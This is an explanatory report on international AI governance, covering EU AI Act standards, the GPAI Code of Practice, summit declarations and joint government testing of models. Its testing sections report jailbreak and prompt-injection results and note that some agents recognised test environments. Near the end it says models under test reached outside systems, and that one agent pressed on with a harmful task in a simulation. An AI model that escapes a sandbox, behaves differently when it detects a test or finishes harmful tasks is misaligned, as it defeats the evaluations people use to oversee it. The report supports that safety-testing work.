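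A hypothetical company, Brackwell, sells software for ranking job applicants in Germany, Canada and Singapore. It has a 42001 certificate, which its customers outside the EU want to see. One feature ranks applicants lower if they have long career gaps. Brackwell has recorded the risk that clients will complain about missing good candidates, and has accepted it. For the German market, it also has to examine whether the feature disadvantages women who took time off to raise children, and whether it can justify any such disadvantage under the Act. A careful company's 42001 file would already cover effects on applicants, but Brackwell would have to assess them again against legal requirements that it did not choose.

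The company must also maintain a strategy for complying with the Act, a system for monitoring the software after sale and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Its internal auditors must check two sets of requirements. A 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity in the EU, and following EN 18286 does not earn a 42001 certificate.

Brackwell can at least avoid running two separate systems. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 let providers build its requirements into their existing processes, and included an annex matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Staff training, document control and many test results can serve both standards. Brackwell still has to duplicate the risk decisions and the evidence for them, which are probably the most expensive part.

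### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

M/613 is a request for standards on high-risk systems and does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which people can use for many tasks. Providers of these models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

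A Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it in less than a year, with input from companies, academics and civil society, and published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission has endorsed the Code, but following it does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which the Commission says only harmonised standards provide. Signing mainly simplifies dealings with the Commission, because officials can check a company against the Code's commitments. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies. Under the Act, harmonised standards for these models could eventually replace the Code.

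The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework that sets out how it will judge risks and which ones it will accept. For each model, it considers at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before release. Then it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The chapter calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, for instance if a company cannot find a qualified one.

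The Code is much more specific about frontier AI than any published ISO standard, but it leaves important decisions to the company, including which level of risk is acceptable. Even its organisational duties need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a single commitment, under which a company has to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: overseeing risk management, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. Roughly, a board committee might do the first job, the managers in charge of a model the second, a chief risk officer the third and internal auditors the fourth. The report provides a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities, on the grounds that this is where clarification is most needed.

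Most of the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, signed the whole Code when it opened for signature in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it and argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

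None of these choices exempted a company from the law. Meta has the same duties under the Act as OpenAI, and xAI must still meet the Act's copyright and transparency duties, even though it declined those chapters of the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It also has powers of inspection. A broken commitment under the Code, unlike one under an ordinary pledge, can serve as evidence that the company has breached the Act.

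### Private committees and fundamental rights

The most serious objection to the route for high-risk systems concerns who makes the decisions. Suppose recruitment software rejects 30 per cent of male applicants and 36 per cent of equally qualified women. Whether the law should tolerate that gap is a question about equality, which one would expect a legislature or a court to answer in a democracy. If a harmonised standard sets a permissible gap, a committee of experts has answered it instead. Omitting the figure does not solve the problem, because the company that sells the software then decides.

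Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took a version of this objection to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public has a right to know who employs the experts. It relied on two judgments of the EU's highest court. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must monitor their drafting closely. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards.

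The Commission replied that legislators set the essential requirements and that it reviews each standard against them before citing it. It added that anyone can comment during the enquiry, and that companies need to take part because the work requires technical expertise. Its examples of other participants were an association of small businesses, which leads the working group for the quality management standard; trade unions, which lead the group on inclusiveness; and the consumer organisation ANEC, which receives an average of 1.37 million euros a year from the EU for standards work of all kinds. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

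The reply on participation is hard to assess. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, but conceded that it holds no official statistics and that the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. An "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about each other's identity or affiliation, so outsiders cannot easily check.

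The argument about review also has a weakness. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that fails to cover the law's requirements, but it accepts that it has no power to interfere in the technical content. In the recruitment example, the decision about equality is part of that technical content. The Commission's own checklist makes this more likely, because a standard that leaves no room for arbitrary choices has to settle matters that the Act left open. EN 18286 largely avoids the problem because it deals with procedures. Its enquiry draft put the method for consulting people about their fundamental rights in an "informative" annex, which is guidance that providers may ignore. The objection will matter more for the standards on risk and data.

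The public also gains a right to read a standard only after the committee has finished writing it. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it, but considers drafts, minutes and experts' contributions to be outside EU law and commercially sensitive. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, but she cannot compel it to act (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's proposal of 6 October for a new law on standardisation would make some cited standards free to read and allow more use of alternatives to them, but Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it.

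## What summits and international declarations commit their signatories to

A summit declaration changes no law and contains little technical detail, so governments can agree on one within weeks, whereas a European standard takes years. For the same reasons, declarations are usually not binding. Governments have issued a declaration at each of the four AI summits since 2023, and smaller groups of states and companies have added their own texts.

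### How a summit text is made

The host government usually drafts the text and sends it to the other delegations, which negotiate the wording until enough governments are willing to sign. An important country can often weaken a sentence by objecting, because the host wants that country to sign. Suppose a draft would have developers "give independent evaluators access to every new model before release". A government with large developers at home asks to add "where appropriate". Every government can now sign, but a developer that refuses access can say that access was not appropriate.

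Signing is voluntary, and national parliaments do not ratify declarations as they do most treaties. No court can enforce them. The summits also have no permanent secretariat, so nobody has the job of asking each signatory a year later what it has done.

A new country hosts each summit and can change its focus. The first two, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, focused narrowly on safety and invited relatively few participants, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. France then renamed the event the AI Action Summit and modelled it on the UN's large climate conferences. President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment in France there, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported. Safety researchers saw the change as a loss, but Atlantic Council's *At the Paris AI Action Summit, the Global South rises* argues that developing countries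 gained from it, because India co-chaired the summit and helped set its agenda.

| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out | Concrete duties | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No country that attended | None; states agreed to identify shared risks and support research | None | None |
| Seoul, May 2024: governments | 10 countries and the EU (leaders' declaration) | China | Cooperation between national AI safety institutes | None | None |
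| Seoul, May 2024: companies | 16 companies, later 20 | Most Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | Set risk thresholds; hold back models that exceed them | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | The companies' own publications |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | US and UK | None on frontier AI safety | None | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | No leading AI power | None; voluntary programmes to share AI tools and knowledge | None | None |

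The Paris statement's priorities included narrowing digital divides and speeding up progress on the UN's development goals (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The UK declined to sign, citing its "national interest", and a government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The United States, by contrast, objected to regulation itself.

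A summit can have lasting effects even when its declaration creates no duties. Governments at Seoul also signed a statement of intent on safety science, which led six months later to the launch of the network of institutes now called NAAIMES (mission statement, International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

### The Seoul commitments for companies

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments place greater demands on developers than any of the four declarations. The Logic reported that the first 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Beijing company Zhipu AI. Four others, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the Chinese developer MiniMax, joined later.

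The text contains eight commitments, and the first four describe a procedure for dealing with severe risks. A company assesses a model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it enough, and explains how it chose them. It describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below each threshold, including protection against theft of the model. Finally, it sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that safeguards keep the risk below the threshold. If they cannot, it must not develop or deploy the model.

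The other four commitments support this procedure. Companies promise to keep improving their methods, to assign staff and resources, to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their risk assessments. They may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or if it is commercially sensitive and disclosing it would do disproportionate harm. They should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

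The Seoul text lets each company set the threshold for intolerable risk, run the tests and judge the results. For example, a developer might define intolerable risk as substantial help with making a dangerous virus, then find in tests that its new model gives such help. It could add a filter that blocks 97 of 100 harmful requests, decide that the remaining three do not amount to substantial help, and release the model. A more cautious company with identical results could withhold its model, and both would be following the text.

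The promise not to develop a model is still unusual, because most safety pledges cover only a model's release. The Seoul text also required companies to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, which was easy to check. It is harder for outsiders to verify whether a company follows its framework when a release is at stake.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

French President Emmanuel Macron returned to the subject of AI safety on 9 November 2026, when he brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which builds on initiatives including the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process. Its signatories commit to "establishing a structured framework for cooperation" with three parts: shared evaluation, responsibilities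 for each kind of actor, and exchange of information.

Governments, developers and researchers promise first to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the evaluations will concentrate on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control over AI systems. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standardised formats and collect them in a public repository. If they do this, a researcher could compare two companies' models without first working out how each company had tested them.

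Developers also promise to give qualified independent experts the means to evaluate their models, to publish known capabilities, limitations and risks, to strengthen internal oversight, and to be able to shut a model down. Governments agree to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. They also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

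The third part covers early warnings and reports of serious incidents. Signatories will also consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* compares the planned incident records to an aircraft's black box because they would preserve the instructions an AI system received, the tools it used and its intermediate decisions. Investigators could use them to reconstruct what happened without relying on the company's account.

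Reports give different numbers of signatories, partly because they mix up signing and attending. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) cites a list from the Canadian prime minister's office that names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Four civil society organisations also signed. Some reports count only seven companies, apparently those whose executives took part in the meeting. Higher counts may include people who only attended, or later signatures, since the Call is still open. The list of named states and companies is the best evidence of which ones had signed on the day of the launch.

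The leaders of the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their countries are not among the signatories. The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting. China, Google and Meta also did not sign, according to BetaKit. Macron nevertheless wrote that he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). No official EU representative appeared on the list of participants, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, although three of the six signatory states (Finland, France and the Netherlands) are EU members.

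*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the Call has no means of enforcement. The criticism is fair, because the French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Call also names no international authority that could order a company to shut a model down, so the company decides when to use the switch. Shutting down a model is also technically difficult if copies are running on servers in several places. The signatories have mainly promised to build an evaluation framework, and until they agree on its tests, nobody can establish that a company has failed them.

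### Calls for a permanent institution

The Paris Call refers to the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September 2026 during the UN General Assembly. The 22 leaders who endorsed it include those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, the UK and France were not among the 22.

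These leaders want developers to be required to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution for standards and verification, but the text does not create that institution or say which AI capabilities would lead the institution to convene governments. No companies signed the text, whereas ten developers made weaker promises under the Paris Call.

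The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 for governments to exchange views and experience, and scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. All member states can take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI and cannot impose duties on anyone. Its main advantage over the summits is that countries do not need a host's invitation, so a small country without an AI industry can attend every meeting.

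China has taken a different approach by starting the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Unlike the summits, a standing organisation can employ staff and work between meetings. But the founders are fewer than a sixth of the UN's members, and the organisation can place requirements on developers only if its member governments agree to them.

### The White House accord and the US-China channel

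The United States has preferred agreements with its own companies and directly with China. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still lead to more outside checking than the summit declarations if the auditors are free to choose what they examine and publish what they find. If each company defines the audit and keeps the report, the audit would be close to a first-party check.

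Four days earlier, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had ended a summit in Washington by agreeing on a channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the governments planned an AI-specific dialogue for November. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power network, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Washington through the channel could prevent retaliation. But the channel would not prevent the break-in, and Washington could send the message only after the company had told the US government.

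Joint testing would go further, because each side would learn something about the other's models before an incident. The September announcements covered communication about incidents, risks and benefits, but not joint tests. Trump also ruled out much of the openness that such tests would need. He claimed that the United States was ahead by at least a year and said he was "not looking to open it up".

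Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Trump told journalists that he and Xi had discussed AI. The meeting produced no agreement on shared tests, and it is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place.

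On the same day, a US rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The two governments can exchange warnings while competing over chips, as Cold War rivals did over nuclear weapons. But the rivalry makes sharing test results harder, because an accurate test of a model's dangerous capabilities also shows how capable the model is overall. Their next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

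### What the United States, China and middle powers want

The US case against global governance of AI is partly about economic growth. Vice President JD Vance warned the Paris summit in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council later that year that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. There are also practical arguments. Most leading developers are American, so Washington can give them orders without other countries' consent. International inspectors would need access to information that foreign governments would like to steal. And a body that must satisfy nearly 200 countries would probably be slow to update its tests.

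Even if these arguments are right, other countries may not be safe in relying on US decisions. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said this showed the danger of depending on a few American providers (AP, 2026). Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). The Trump administration is evidently willing to restrict AI companies when it sees a security risk. It objects mainly to letting an international body make that decision.

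China argues that a few countries and companies should not control AI or write its rules alone. Premier Li Qiang made this case when he proposed the Shanghai organisation in July 2025, and offered to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries. The complaint has substance, because the early summits were small and by invitation, and US chip controls prevent some countries from building advanced AI themselves. But an organisation based in Shanghai also serves China's own interests, by giving it influence over the agenda and potential customers for its models. China did not join the September call either, which leaves some doubt about how much outside verification it would accept.

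Middle powers such as Canada, Norway and India use models that they do not control and would share the damage from a serious failure. Common rules would give them some influence over developers in the United States and China. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that Canadian experts have discussed a coalition for this purpose, but that one policy adviser doubted it could do much by itself. The adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada does not have enough chips to make such a demand count. The adviser thought that middle powers could still draw attention to dangers and help build safety mechanisms.

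Governments also disagree about priorities. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged developing countries to ensure their concerns "do not get deprioritised", according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*. He wants countries to share AI tools as well as safety rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supports technical cooperation on risk assessment but stresses that states may supervise models in different ways. Other governments want access to advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that leaders at the June summit discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" that access. A government hoping to join the scheme has a reason not to press Washington too hard on oversight.

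### Whether more forums mean more coverage

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the same G7 summit for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards. Since then, governments have created or announced at least five new texts, channels or organisations, and more are likely. The UK intends to make AI prominent in its 2027 G20 presidency. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reports that Japan wants to host an AI summit and that Macron supports the plan.

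Several forums can cover more than a single one could, and some of these commitments might not exist if governments had insisted on one. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord but are not on the Paris list, while Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere are on the Paris list but did not sign the accord. The United States and China would probably not accept the institution proposed in September, but they agreed to a channel for incidents.

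The danger is forum shopping, in which a state or company joins the least demanding arrangement and uses it to deflect pressure to join a stricter one. A government can point to its signature in New Delhi when asked why it won't support mandatory tests. Google and Meta could similarly point to the external audit they have promised under the accord, although they have not joined the Paris signatories in promising to publish test results in a common format.

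It is hard to prove that weaker declarations replace stronger ones, because nobody knows what a government would have signed if the weaker option had not existed. Canada, Finland and Norway endorsed both the September call and the Paris Call, so for them the weaker text did not replace the stronger one. France's case is less clear. It was not among the first supporters of the September call, which sought mandatory testing and a possible UN institution, and seven weeks later it launched the Paris Call, which included neither. It may have preferred a text that companies would sign to one they would ignore.

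Overlap also creates practical problems. Suppose an American company's AI agent steals data from hospitals in Germany, China and Canada. The company may have to report to the European Commission under the AI Act. If it signed the Paris Call, it has also promised to help with early warnings. The US government might use its channel with the Chinese government to warn it. These arrangements may differ in how they define a serious incident, what details reports should include and where the reports are kept. Small countries can't send experts to every forum to resolve these differences, but a large company can.

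The Paris signatories have agreed to harmonise how they assess and report serious incidents. Other governments could use the same definitions and reporting form without signing the Call, and the United States and China could use them in the US-China channel. The United States could do so without accepting a global regulator. Using the same definitions and form would also remove one excuse companies have for reporting late.

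## How government institutes develop common tests for advanced AI

Countries that share a safety standard for AI also need to share a way of measuring whether models meet it. For example, several countries might agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it can solve more than 65 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. One country's testing institute might give the model ten attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, while another institute allows only one attempt. The same model could then exceed the threshold in the first country but not in the second, even though both institutes applied the rule correctly.

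NAAIMES, the network of government testing institutes, is trying to develop common tests for advanced AI, and the Paris Call relies on its work. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has no regulatory power, although a member may have its own, as the European Commission does under the AI Act.

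### The change of name

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and the members wanted the science of evaluation to keep up with the technology. The US account, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), is more openly political and presents American participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

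Dropping "safety" from the network's name invites the criticism that its members have turned from preventing harm to helping companies sell AI. Their work since then partly supports this. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no published joint exercise more recent than one from July 2025. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the members completed in July 2026, does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, or studies of whether a model makes people better at a task. The members say they may cover these later. However, the exercises under the old name were also mainly about methods, and safety tests must measure well to help prevent harm.

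### Three joint testing exercises

The members have published results from three joint exercises. The United States, the UK and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024. According to Adan and colleagues, the pilot's report names only those three countries' institutes, and it gives results for Swahili and Yoruba without documenting any African role in the analysis.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models stay safe outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from nine members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set contained about 700 prompts per language, though the institutes translated only part of it for some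 languages. The prompts were requests for help with violent crime, other crimes, copyright violations or access to private information, or attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions ("jailbreaks"). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and used a third model to judge the responses. People who knew each language then judged the same responses.

On average, these human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but no language fell more than about 10 to 15 per cent behind. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japan's results, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. Both models, however, protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

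The judge model disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese responses and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. Often it accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. Korea's four human reviewers also disagreed with one another in several cases, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Canada's reviewers noticed that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright has expired. A common set of questions can therefore measure different things in different countries, even with a perfect translation.

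The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Nine members took part, not including the United States. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages (the earlier ten, minus Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi). Some tasks openly requested something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others made a harmless request but required the agent to read a file containing a malicious instruction. A third group was risky because the request was unclear, for instance when two possible recipients of a message had the same name.

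A large closed model passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller open model passed 14 to 35 per cent. The members did not name the models. These figures reflect both safety and competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not get its tools to work. Canada's reviewers found that in Farsi the agents often left harmful tasks half finished because they could not operate the translated tools. The reviewers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

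The UK led the second part, on hacking. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 puzzles from two existing benchmarks, usually with ten attempts at each. The models succeeded in more than half their attempts on the easier benchmark and about a tenth or fewer on the harder one. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting the institutes varied. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), led to almost no additional successes.

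### Who ran the models

In each exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and reviewed the Kiswahili responses, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any of the three exercises. They found none for Canada either, so national wealth does not fully explain how the work was divided. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

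The division of work still affects how far a country can trust the results. An institute that writes tasks but cannot run them has no way to repeat a test if it doubts the outcome. In the third exercise, the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but Singapore controlled the instructions for the judge models. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

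The exercises also provide little evidence on whether two institutes get the same score from the same test. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with slightly different computing arrangements, but the main findings do not compare their scores with Singapore's. In the hacking tests, three institutes started from the same set-up and varied different settings, and the published analysis combines their runs. France and Korea also used other models when trying out changes, so their scores differ for more than one reason.

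Canada's chapter on the third exercise gives the large model's pass rate in English as 57.1 per cent, while France's gives 60 per cent for the same set of results. The two institutes may have excluded different tasks, since reviewers could mark some as impossible to judge.

### What an eight-point gap means

Suppose two institutes each test a different model on 100 tasks. The first records 60 successes and the second 68. It is tempting to conclude that the second model is more capable, but chance alone could easily produce such a gap. If the two sets of results are independent samples, the standard error of the gap is:

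√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 100) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from roughly −5 to +21 points. The second model could be slightly worse than the first or much better, so the results are too imprecise to show whether the models differ. With the same success rates, each institute would need about 275 tasks before the interval excluded zero.

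The institutes could learn more if both used the same 100 tasks and shared the result for each task. If the second model solved the same 60 tasks as the first and eight more, all eight differences would favour the second model. Two equally capable models would produce such a one-sided result less than once in 100 comparisons. If the institutes published only the totals, 60 and 68, readers could not see that every difference favoured the same model.

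Running more tasks reduces random error but not the effect of different methods, which can exceed eight points. In the second exercise, for example, Japan's reviewers and the judge model rated the same 400 responses from one model. The reviewers accepted 319 (79.8 per cent) and the judge model accepted 359 (89.8 per cent), so the choice of scorer alone changed the result by ten points.

Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. On the easier hacking benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. A task solved once in ten attempts scores 0.1 if the attempts are averaged, but 1 if a single correct attempt is enough.

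An agent's tools and test environment can have a similar effect. One hacking task required a file from the internet that the agents could not reach from the test environment, and both agents failed all ten attempts. If 12 of 100 tasks had this problem, an institute that blocked internet access could record up to 12 fewer successes than one that allowed it. In the actual exercise, removing a tool had less effect because the agents usually found another way to do the same thing.

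Seah and colleagues also tried two different prompts for the hacking agents. The average scores changed by less than six points, and the difference was not statistically significant. A prompt with a more basic flaw could distort the scores more. For example, if it does not explain the required answer format, an automatic scorer might reject 12 of 68 correct answers.

Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a bigger effect. On the easier benchmark, one model's average score fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest settings. A model that starts at 60 per cent would lose about 23 points. (The summary of findings attributes this sensitivity to the other model, apparently by mistake.) When two governments' results differ by eight points, their institutes should first compare the settings they used.

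### The practices that members have agreed on

In February 2026, the members published eight practices and five open questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The July guidance gives more detail on most of the practices.

| Practice agreed in February 2026 | What the July guidance adds |
|---|---|
| Set a clear objective | Define which ability the test measures and what it leaves out |
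| Make the test transparent and repeatable | Record the model version, provider, settings and code, and keep full logs |
| Test either best or typical performance, depending on the purpose | Try out prompts on one set of tasks and use a separate set for the final score |
| Build in quality checks | Start with small runs and read transcripts |
| Report each evaluation separately | Label the logs of each run; no detailed rules for reports |
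| Make the main findings easy to understand | No detailed rules |
| Strengthen the validity of results | Report uncertainty, work out how many tasks the test needs and use realistic conditions |
| Consider different languages and cultures | No detailed rules |

The empty last row is odd, because the members had spent two joint exercises learning how translations and local laws affect results.

The July guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks with automatic scoring. They should first define their objective, then choose a benchmark that fits it. They should avoid one on which all the leading models already score near the top, and check whether the models may have seen the answers in training. The scoring rules should be the same for every model, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to measure the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold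 another back.

Next, the evaluators adjust the prompts and settings. The guidance suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for adjustments and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. If the evaluators used every task for adjustments, they may end up with prompts that work well only on those tasks. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, how much reasoning effort they allowed, and which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can perform differently on different servers. If another model does the scoring, they should compare a sample of its decisions with human ones.

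The remaining advice concerns the code and the test run. Evaluators should number each version of their code, keep its parts separate so that others can reuse them, and describe known limitations. They should save the tested model's output and the judge model's decisions. Afterwards, they should look for signs that the tested model found the answers online, noticed that it was in a test, or ran on a faulty server.

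Under most of this advice, evaluators make their own choices and explain them. Two institutes could therefore follow all of it and still report very different scores for the same model. A third institute could at least use their records to find out why, which is often impossible now. The guidance is voluntary, and the network does not check who follows it.

The five questions left open in February were whether evaluators should start from a theory of how an ability could cause harm, what to prioritise with limited resources, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers that members have since published on three of these. France's institute advises evaluators to identify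 the decision a test will inform and to start with a light version of the test. Canada's argues for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold weapons-related test data and methods for bypassing safeguards. Singapore's recommends realistic test environments and measures that cover how a system reached its result.

### When the test itself causes harm

The members' next priority is guidance on agents. This is urgent because in 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems. Hacking tests are risky because testers give an agent tools and tell it to break into something, sometimes with its safeguards off. If the test environment is not properly sealed, the agent can attack real targets.

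There appears to be no shared standard for containing such an agent during tests. The July guidance excludes tests of agents and refers readers elsewhere for advice on setting up a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can run code. To stop models from cheating, it recommends careful sandboxing and switching off internet access where a test doesn't need it. Its glossary adds that sandboxes reduce security risks. The guidance doesn't say who should check the isolation before a test, when testers must stop, or whom they must warn if an agent escapes.

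In Singapore's part of the members' exercise, the tools only simulated actions such as sending money, so agents could not harm anyone outside it. But some agents identified their environment as simulated, and one went ahead with a harmful task while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do with real tools.

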